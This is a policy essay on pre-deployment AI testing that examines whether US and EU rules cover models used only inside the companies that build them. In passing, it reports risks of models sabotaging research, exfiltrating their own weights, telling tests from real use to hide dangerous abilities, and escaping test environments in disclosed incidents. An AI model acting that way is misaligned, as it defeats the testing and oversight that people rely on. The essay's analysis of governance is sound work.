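# The discrete-release assumption in pre-deployment AI testing

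## What a release gate is and what it takes for granted

Pre-deployment testing checks an artificial intelligence model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. For example, testers try to find out whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into a computer network without human guidance. Based on the results, the company releases the model, releases it with extra protections, or holds it back. A release gate is a safety test or review that must finish before a model becomes available outside the company.

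Much of the safety testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) happens at gates of this kind. This arrangement depends on the discrete-release assumption, the belief that AI risk enters the world at identifiable launch events, so that testing at launch covers it. A law, agreement or company policy depends on this assumption, even if nobody consciously holds it, whenever a launch is the only event for which it requires an assessment.

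### How a frontier model comes to be

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers train the network by repeatedly feeding it examples and adjusting the weights to reduce its mistakes.

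The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to run the network through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint is already a working model that someone could test, copy or use.

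Developers then refine the base model through post-training, in which they train it further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This includes safety tuning, which is meant to make the model less harmful, for instance by getting it to refuse requests for weapon instructions. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so when a model counts as finished is partly their decision.

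Next, developers connect the model to other software. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Scaffolding is the software around a model (tools, memory, prompts, other agents) that lets it do more without retraining. A model that can do little more than answer questions in a plain chat window can, with the same weights, work fairly independently once it has a browser, a notebook and permission to run programs.

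Internal deployment means that the company that built a model uses it for real work, whether or not it ever releases the model. External deployment gives customers or the public access, usually through an app or an interface that other companies' software can call. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. After launch, developers monitor how people use the system, retrain parts of it and connect it to new sources of information. These stages overlap and repeat, so a model may already be in use before its launch and may keep changing afterward.

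### What happens at the gate

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of large AI developers, describes three ways of testing for dangerous abilities. The fastest is to run the new model on standard sets of questions and compare its scores with those of an older model that the company already judged safe enough. This takes days, and it is often the only testing needed for a model well behind the frontier.

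Where it does not, testers look for bottlenecks, the skills that experts believe stand between an attacker and serious harm. If novices who want to make a pathogen usually fail at the laboratory bench, the testers check whether the model can talk a novice through bench work. This check can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings are worrying. In the most demanding method, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the central steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates.

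All of this depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with clearer instructions, more attempts or better tools, so a low score can result from either limited ability or poor elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that a reassuring result from a simulated attack may reflect the limits of the experiment.

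The developer usually publishes the findings in a system card, a document that describes a model, its tests and its safeguards. System cards are dated and can change after publication. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and amended it six days later to explain which alignment tests it had built after training, and to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

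### Where the gate came from

The release gate comes from product safety, where testing before sale is the norm, as with crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. In July 2023 the US government applied the idea to AI. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed up to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which open under the heading "Ensuring Products are Safe Before Introducing Them to the Public". The companies promised internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it. They also promised to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, so they had considered some dangers before launch, but they tied the testing promise to release. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that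 the promises about particular systems covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time.

Company policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, came next. The first appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, and twelve had published theirs by December 2025. In a typical framework, the company names dangerous levels of ability in advance and commits to particular protections once a model reaches them. Nine of the twelve companies set out when or how often they will test, and seven say they intend to draw out a model's full capabilities when they do.

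In August 2024, NIST, the US standards agency, published *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind in the country, which provided for the institute's government testers to receive major new models before and after their public release. A trigger is the event that makes an assessment due under a law, an agreement or a policy. The announcement describes access only in relation to public release, so it is unclear whether the institute would have any occasion to examine a model that a company built and kept to itself. American and European laws have since added their own triggers.

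METR found that the frameworks typically include checks during training and after deployment, not only at launch. OpenAI's framework also has a level called Critical, at which the company must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model was its first to reach this level for cybersecurity, and that it had tightened the isolation of its internal systems and encrypted checkpoints. Some of OpenAI's protection against cybersecurity risks was therefore in place before launch.

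### METR's case against relying on the launch

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* begins by comparing AI to ordinary products. METR, which had done pre-deployment testing itself, accepted the comparison where it fits. Testing before launch suits a product that is dangerous mainly once customers have it. A car with bad brakes, for example, harms very few people while it sits in the factory yard. If most of the risk from AI came from malicious users or mass adoption, testing before release would catch it in the same way.

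METR argues that a powerful model can also endanger people who never use it, even while it is still on the company's own computers. Someone may steal the weights, and a launch test does little about that. Employees may secretly misuse the model for their own ends, and a test run after internal use has begun cannot prevent it. Or the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or win over human supporters, possibly even during training.

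METR notes that a company can end the risk from its customers by taking a model off the market, and the risk from internal use by stopping that use. Stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist and remain worth stealing. METR therefore compares AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must have strong security long before anyone deploys anything. It recommends that companies forecast what their next models will be able to do, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, secure the weights, monitor their own use and disclose more about unreleased models.

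METR did agree in the essay that launch testing can prevent many harms, such as outsiders using a company's model for cybercrime, and called it probably necessary for responsible development, though insufficient. It did not want companies to stop testing, but it wanted more work on the other measures, which it considered far more neglected.

The essay is limited as evidence because METR argued about which harms are possible and did not try to measure how often they happen. How much weight it deserves depends on how capable the models are and what has gone wrong during internal use. Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted risks in much the same way. It said that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide deployment, so developers can test for it close to release. Autonomous behaviour, deception that could undermine the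 tests themselves, and abilities that a sophisticated thief would want may all pose risks earlier. METR and the Forum therefore agree that some risks arise before release, but neither document establishes how large a share of the total those risks make up.

### Finding the assumptions in a plan

METR's essay is mostly about what can go wrong before a launch. A release gate also depends on other beliefs, and a planning method from the US military helps separate them.

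In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed at RAND, a non-profit research institute, for US Army planners who were trying to think thirty years ahead. They started from the existing plan and looked for its assumptions. Planners had usually extended current trends into a single most likely future, but after the Cold War no single future looked very likely. They define an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan, and as vulnerable if plausible events within the planning period could overturn it. Dewar calls important assumptions load-bearing in his 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The assumptions to worry about are those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

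Dewar explains this with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan collapses if the other person does not come, so that person's availability is load-bearing. On a first date it is vulnerable as well, while for a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe. Once planners know which assumptions are both load-bearing and vulnerable, they can do several things about them:

- They can choose signposts, events or measures fixed in advance which show that an assumption is failing. A forecast of rain on the morning of the dinner is one.
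- They can take shaping actions, which help the assumption to hold, such as reserving the table or having an unreliable car repaired.
- They can take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure, such as asking a neighbour beforehand whether the car next door would be free on Friday.

The same categories apply to a developer that assumes nobody will steal a model before its launch. Encrypting the checkpoints is a shaping action. Agreeing on a procedure for warning the authorities after a theft is a hedging action, and an attempted break-in at the data centre would be a signpost.

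Dewar and colleagues wrote that nothing in the short term can prove that a way of planning works, and that the fairer test is whether planners find it useful. In the later book, Dewar writes that organisations often forget the assumptions that made a plan succeed, because these become part of standard procedure and nobody thinks to challenge them. The method therefore seems well suited to release gates, since testing before launch began as an analogy with consumer products and is now routine.

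### The four premises

Even if a model passes a competent and honest test at its launch, four other conditions must hold for the public to be safe from the dangers the testers looked for. The failure of any one would be a reason to change the testing regime. The conditions fail for different reasons and need different repairs, so the following sections check them one at a time, in the order given here.

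The before-release premise is that nothing seriously harmful happens before launch. But a company might give its newest model to its own engineers as a programming assistant, with access to live servers. A month before the safety test is due to start, the model could misread an instruction and wipe a database of customer records. A stricter test at launch would not have helped those customers, who have never used the model and may not know it exists.

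The same-version premise is that people use the version that was tested. Suppose outside testers receive a checkpoint three weeks before launch, and the developer keeps training the model to make it more helpful. The launched version then answers questions that the tested one refused. This can happen without bad faith, because developers routinely alternate between training and testing. More than one version may also be in use. In 2026, Anthropic released a single new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Evidence that Fable's safeguards work is not evidence about whether Mythos is safe. A model also may not have a single launch date. GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations,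 with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

A further premise is stability, meaning that the model does not change enough after the test to invalidate the result. This premise can fail through routine changes, such as when a developer loosens an overcautious filter after users complain. Anthropic announced at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests, and that it aimed to reduce these false alarms as it refined them. Such maintenance is sensible, and a single adjustment may make no difference to safety, but twenty might. The model can change as long as the changes remain small enough for the old result to stand. Somebody has to decide how small that is, and a re-test rule sets the limit by naming the changes that require a new assessment.

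Finally, the ceiling premise is that the test found close to the most that anyone can get the model to do. For example, a model might fail a set of difficult hacking problems when testers give it only a plain chat window. Six months later, a hobbyist could connect the same model to a web browser and a program that lets it check its work and try again, and see it solve them. The weights are identical, so the stability premise may well have held even though the ceiling premise failed. More elicitation during testing would have narrowed the gap between the two results, but testers cannot try tools that nobody has invented yet.

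The model's own behaviour can widen the gap further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected before deployment. The report also describes the opposite error, in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but worse on real tasks. A launch test may therefore understate or overstate what a model can do, but only understatement breaks the premise that the test result is a ceiling on the model's abilities.

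## Finding the trigger in American rules

The United States has no single rule for when a company must test an AI model. It has a presidential order, agreements between developers and a federal testing centre, laws in California and New York, an accord that six companies signed at the White House, and a changing set of bills in Congress. Some of these depend entirely on the discrete-release assumption and others only partly. Readers can rarely tell which from titles and press releases, because the answer usually depends on how the text defines a word or two.

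### Five questions to put to a rule

Five questions bring out what a rule takes for granted. They work equally well on laws, agreements and company policies.

1. Which event makes a test due? This is the trigger. The word for it is often "deploy", so the definitions at the front of a text can matter more than the duties that follow. If "deploy" means giving the model to someone outside the company, the rule is a release gate.
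2. What object does the test cover? It may be one checkpoint, a finished model with its safeguards, a company's written account of its own risks, or the company's controls as a whole.
3. What change makes a new test due? The best answer is a re-test rule that an outsider could apply. Many texts leave the company to decide whether a change is big enough.
4. What is exempt? Some exemptions are explicit, such as one for scientific research. Others follow from a size threshold, from geography, or from the fact that nobody has to take part.
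5. Who could see a breach? If only the company knows that it missed a test, the duty is hard to enforce.

A rule's event shows whether it relies on the before-release premise, its object shows whether it relies on the same-version premise, and its re-test rule shows whether it relies on the stability premise. This procedure mostly can't show whether a rule relies on the ceiling premise, because that depends on how hard the testers tried, which rules seldom specify. Exemptions and visibility determine how much the other answers matter in practice.

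A hypothetical company can serve as a test for each rule. It finishes training a model in January and gives it to its own engineers in February. All year it keeps retraining the model and connecting it to new internal tools, and it never sells the model to anyone. If a rule requires nothing of this company, the rule depends on the discrete-release assumption.

### Rules that wait for a release

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), called it his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, sixty days to set up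 a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures models' advanced cyber capabilities and sets the level at which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

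The trigger is therefore a planned release that comes before the public launch. The imaginary model never goes to a partner, so the 30-day window never applies to it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that handed its model over one day before the partners received it would still be within the framework. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), reported that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14.

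The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order does not require the version that the government examines to be the one that partners or customers later use, and no later change to the model triggers a second examination.

The framework is voluntary, so a developer cannot breach it. The order also expressly rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or permit. The law firm WilmerHale explained in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that the government gets no veto and developers keep control over when they release. Outsiders would struggle to judge how well the framework works, since the benchmarking is classified. On 4 August, three days after the sixty days ran out, Sen. Mark Warner's office announced a letter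 in which five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security. The announcement, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), added that basic questions about carrying out the order remained open.

The order supplements an older arrangement. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute's successor is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The accounting firm EY noted that some developers had agreed to give the government early access before Trump signed the order, and that the administration had announced CAISI arrangements on 5 May. According to WilmerHale, the new element is classified evaluation by national security agencies. The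 2024 agreements went further than the order in one respect, because testers with access after release can retest a model that has changed. However, the public announcement of those agreements did not specify any change that would require a retest.

A mandatory rule can also fail to cover the imaginary model. On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Kwon and Casper, two researchers at MIT, compared the bill's definitions in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). The bill broadly covers anyone developing advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and every such developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But it defines "deploy" as releasing a model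 or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying without complying would not apply to a model that stays inside.

The company with the imaginary model might well be violating its duty to participate. But the department would have to know about the company before it could ask for anything, and Kwon and Casper point out that the violation could last for years unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model. This is a strange result for a bill that would have evaluators look for scheming and loss of human control, dangers that can arise when a company runs a powerful model on its own systems with fewer safeguards.

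### The case for a light rule at launch

Supporters of the voluntary approach regard its limits as strengths. Trump opens the order by crediting America's lead in AI to its talent and its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". He wants the best and most secure technology in use quickly, with government and industry working together on security. The cut from 90 days to 30 fits this view, since American defenders go without a finished model while it waits for inspection.

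A voluntary rule is also quick to create. The order gave agencies sixty days to design a framework, while AIREA was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026, more than three months after its introduction. A voluntary rule also keeps the burden on companies low, because they can decline terms they find too costly.

Perhaps the best argument for using a launch as the trigger is that both the company and the government know when it has happened. Kwon and Casper, who are critical of launch-based rules, accept that assessment before deployment works when deployment is a discrete event. They also note that once a product is on the market, users, journalists, researchers and competitors all generate information about it. A regulator can therefore see when a duty tied to release fell due, which is much harder when the duty is tied to events inside the company.

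The case for giving access before release is strong for the problem the order mainly addresses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order as a partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities. Criminals who want to use a new model to break into hospitals and banks have to wait for its release or steal it. Giving defenders the model a few weeks earlier lets them patch some vulnerabilities first, so the 30 days are useful even if the government's testers find nothing new.

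The same reasoning offers no protection against a model that causes damage while only its developer is using it, and it doesn't help with a developer that declines to take part. The companies that volunteer may not be the ones whose models most need checking.

It is also uncertain whether the burden will stay low. EY reported that some opponents of the order feared it could lead to mandatory reviews and would create risks for companies that did not participate. WilmerHale thought the order's provisions might well end up in government procurement standards and contracts. Companies that wanted federal business might then have little choice but to participate.

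### State laws that reach inside the company

Kwon and Casper consider two state laws the most explicit attempts to address internal use of AI models among the frameworks they studied. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Their provisions on internal use are nearly identical.

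At first sight both laws contain ordinary release gates. To "deploy" a frontier model means making it available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new one. But large developers have further duties, and these do not depend on a release:

- They must publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
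- They must review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of risk from internal use.
- They must report critical safety incidents, and note whether internal use was involved.

So the company with the imaginary model would have to submit something to the state every three months, even if it never announced a product. This departs from the discrete-release assumption by adding a fixed schedule as a second trigger, which, unlike a launch, a company cannot avoid by keeping a model private.

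The other internal trigger is weaker, because neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to how long or how heavily employees use a model, how far they integrate it with other systems, or how much they rely on its output. Companies rarely switch to a new internal tool in a single day. A few engineers try it, a team adopts it, and eventually the company would have trouble working without it. At almost any point in this process, a company could argue in good faith that its use was not yet extensive.

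The laws also let the developer set the re-test rule. Its framework must state how it decides that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do considerably more, even though the company judged each change too small to report. The quarterly summary limits how long this can go on, but it omits the underlying test results, and the state has no independent way to check it.

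The two states differ most in how easily officials could detect a breach. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. This gives officials there a list of companies to watch, while California must work out which companies its law covers. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, though both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

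California protects whistleblowers whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers there must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their concerns. RAISE has no equivalent. When nobody outside the company can see a model, these provisions may be more valuable than registration, which identifies the company, because only an insider can reveal that its last quarterly summary left out an alarming test.

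RAISE also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It might not cover an unreleased model if the servers that hold it and the staff who work on it are all elsewhere.

### An accord with no launch and no penalty

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 has the broadest trigger of these instruments and the least force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training as well as deployment. An internal team and an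 outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord focuses mainly on the company's controls, and the duty applies whether or not the model has launched. The imaginary model would be covered from its first day of training. The companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments.

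But the text runs to a single page, plus signatures. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported differing views among the people involved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that trust and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but called the accord only "a start".

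In this arrangement, only the outside auditor could see a breach without being part of the company. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that nobody audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter requirements, but her objection is valid regardless. In Mascellino's description of the four layers, the auditor reports to the board, and no layer includes a report to a regulator or the public. If a company hired a lenient auditor, or its board ignored a critical one, outsiders might never find out.

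### Three gaps, and what has happened to them

Kwon and Casper trace the weaknesses of these rules to assumptions that lawmakers inherited from the regulation of ordinary products: that companies develop a product before deploying it, that the risk comes from outside use, and that duties begin when the product reaches the market. They find that these assumptions leave three gaps in both American rules and the EU's AI Act. First, the scope is unclear, so a company may not know, or may not admit, that its internal use counts. Second, compliance happens at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously and can split into several variants. Third, regulators cannot find out independently which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Regulators of other dangerous technologies get more information. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators have inspectors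 at the plants, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before and during testing.

Their analysis describes the rules as they stood in January 2026. The June order changed little about their scope, because its 30-day window opens only before a planned release. The accord does cover training, so it avoids the question of what counts as extensive use, but it places only a moral obligation on six companies.

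The gap between assessments has narrowed in writing but not in practice. The order added another one-time examination. The accord's monitoring during training and deployment would be continuous if companies did it thoroughly, but the accord doesn't specify any change that would require a new assessment.

A few officials are now better informed. The NSA may learn about a model while its developer is still building it, if the developer comes forward. But because the benchmarking is classified, the public and state regulators may learn very little from it.

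Congress could change these rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call (2026) reported they wanted to revise before formally introducing it. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI. CAISI-licensed auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and each violation would cost a developer $1 million. The audits would give the federal government outside verification that neither state law has. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode the quarterly summaries required in California and New York, it would remove the most frequent legal duty that doesn't depend on a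 launch or an accident. That would widen the gaps in scope and timing, even if the audits gave regulators better information.

The federal FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would do more about unreleased models. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill would create a public registry of large frontier developers and require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Any one of four triggers would make an event a critical safety incident, and three of them require no harm. A company could therefore have to report an internal near miss, and the registry would give officials a list of companies to question.

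Other proposals again tie testing to a model's launch. The Secure AI Development Act, which Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced in July, would require testing of the most advanced models before deployment but keep incident reporting voluntary. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, analysed a bill that would give the NSA 21 days to test a covered model and require the provider to supply the model's weights. Release would not depend on finishing the tests, and the bill leaves open what happens if the 21 days run out.

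In September 2026 Semafor reported that only one AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027, and Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting it. Cruz said it covers catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

States may copy one another's laws. The think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees a consensus emerging around safety frameworks that companies publish and follow, with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts sharing priorities with the laws in California and New York. Legislators who borrow California's text should add a definition of "extensively", which the California law leaves undefined.

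The table below applies the five questions to the six main instruments. Its entries for SB 53, RAISE and AIREA follow Kwon and Casper's reading of the texts in January 2026.

| Instrument | Event that makes a test or report due | Object | Change that makes a new one due | Exempt | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (2024 terms; voluntary) | Public release, with access before and after it | Major new models | None in the announcement | Companies without an agreement; perhaps models that stay internal | The company and the government's testers |
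| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners, with access up to 30 days earlier | Cyber capabilities of a "covered frontier model" | None | Any developer that declines; models below the classified threshold; models that stay internal | Nobody, since no duty exists to breach |
| California SB 53 (law) | Release to a third party; "extensive" internal use; each quarter; a critical incident | The developer's own risk assessments, which the state sees as summaries | Whatever the developer's framework specifies | Smaller developers, from the internal-use duties | Employees with whistleblower protection; the state, if the company reports |
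| New York RAISE Act (law) | Same as SB 53, plus registration every two years | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, plus models with no link to New York | The state, which knows the companies but not their internal models |
| AIREA (bill) | Release outside the developer's custody; a request from the Department of Energy | The model, including code, training data and weights | No clear rule; annual updates go to Congress | In practice, models that stay internal | The department, once a model is released or an insider speaks up |
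| White House Accord (voluntary) | None; monitoring runs through training and deployment | The company's controls and its models' capabilities and alignment | None | Companies that did not sign | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee |

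## Finding the trigger in European Union law

The European Union has one main law for AI, while the United States has a patchwork of laws. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect a year later. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. But it is still unclear whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. The answer depends on two legal terms, two exemptions for research and a few sentences in the preamble that seem to conflict.

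### Two events, and what each applies to

The Act attaches duties to "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the definitions. A company places an AI system or model on the market when it first makes it available there, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, to the organisation that will use it or "for own use" in the Union.

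"Placing on the market" is close to what most people would call a launch. "Putting into service" is broader. A bank that builds a system to score its own loan applicants has put it into service, even if it never sells the system.

However, read literally, the Act applies both triggers only to AI systems, while the general-purpose models inside them have only the launch trigger. *Article 2*, the provision on scope, which AI Act Explorer reproduces online, covers companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

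This difference matters because the duty to test for dangerous abilities applies to models, specifically general-purpose models with systemic risk. These have capabilities advanced enough to affect public health, safety or society at scale. Under the rule, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce risks from their development, sale and use. Most of the Act's duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as hiring or credit scoring. So even if the Act covers a company's internal coding assistant as a system, it doesn't follow that anyone has to test the underlying model for hacking ability.

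### The case that internal use is covered

The most thorough treatment of this problem is Pistillo's *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a chapter of a legal commentary. He calls the question open but concludes that the Act covers most internal deployment, using different arguments for systems and for models.

For systems, Pistillo's best argument is the definition of putting into service, because it mentions the provider's own use. The definition of an AI system does not limit who may give the system instructions or use its output. If a developer gives an internal system to its staff in Dublin, it seems to have supplied that system for its own use in the Union. This reading fits the text, although Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret "in the Union".

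Two other parts of Article 2 concern where the Act applies, which matters because many leading developers are American. The Act covers "deployers" located in the Union, meaning organisations that use a system under their own authority. It also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its European staff, who use them. Both arguments fit the wording well, but they bring systems under the Act, so on their own they don't trigger the testing duties in Article 55.

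Pistillo also considers a wider reading of "placing on the market", which would cover models directly. The definition includes supply for use in the course of a commercial activity, and another EU law, on products linked to deforestation, counts use in a trader's own business as commercial. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this is the phrase's natural meaning, and the wider reading would remove most of the difference between the Act's two triggers. This is his weakest argument from the text, although the guidelines make it hard to dismiss.

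For models, he is more persuaded by an argument based on the systems that contain them. A model can do little useful work inside a company until engineers connect it to files, tools and permissions. Once they do, it is part of an AI system, and the company puts that system into service when it gives it to European staff. According to AI Act Explorer's *Recital 97*, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The duties for models, including those in Article 55, then apply.

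A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble that explains what lawmakers meant. However, the next sentence of this recital removes the duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could say that this describes its coding assistant exactly. The sentence after that adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

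The recital is most naturally read as a rule, an exception, and a limit on that exception for the most capable models, so the exception would give a frontier developer little help. The developer could still reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those that apply after a real market launch, and that a recital can't add a trigger that Article 2 leaves out. Pistillo cites EU court rulings that are useful to both sides, since a recital can help interpret a rule but can't override it. The dispute is therefore about whether Recital 97 explains what "placing on the market" means or extends it. It seems more likely to explain the phrase, which is vague enough to need explaining.

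Pistillo also argues that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover a company's weaker, specialised internal systems while leaving out its most capable ones. That would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk. But he concedes that lawmakers gave general-purpose models lighter duties in other respects, so the oddity doesn't prove that they meant to include them here.

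The imaginary company from the discussion of American rules uses a model all year and never sells it. The Act therefore probably covers the model if some of the company's engineers work in the Union, but probably doesn't if all of them work in California and no output reaches Europe.

### Two exemptions for research

Article 2(6) exempts any system or model that a company has "specifically developed" for scientific research and uses for that "sole purpose". Developers might argue that using a model to help design the next one counts as research, but the words "specifically" and "sole" make this difficult for a general-purpose model that the company also uses to write product code or intends to sell, because that model has more than one purpose. Recital 25, in the AI Act Explorer, treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research and states that any other system used for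 research remains subject to the Act.

The Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up a production process. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception. It would not cover a system that looks for ways to use a company's chips more efficiently.

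The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but clearly scientific, and EU data protection law treats scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also hard to determine, because a basic discovery in one year may become part of a commercial model in the next. The exemption also refers to systems "or" models, so it is unclear whether a company could build a research-only system around a general-purpose model and claim that the system is exempt. Still, a frontier model in everyday use across a company would have trouble meeting the word "sole" under any of these readings.

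Article 2(8) gives developers a much better argument, at least for early work. It excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion covers commercial as well as scientific research and has no "sole purpose" condition.

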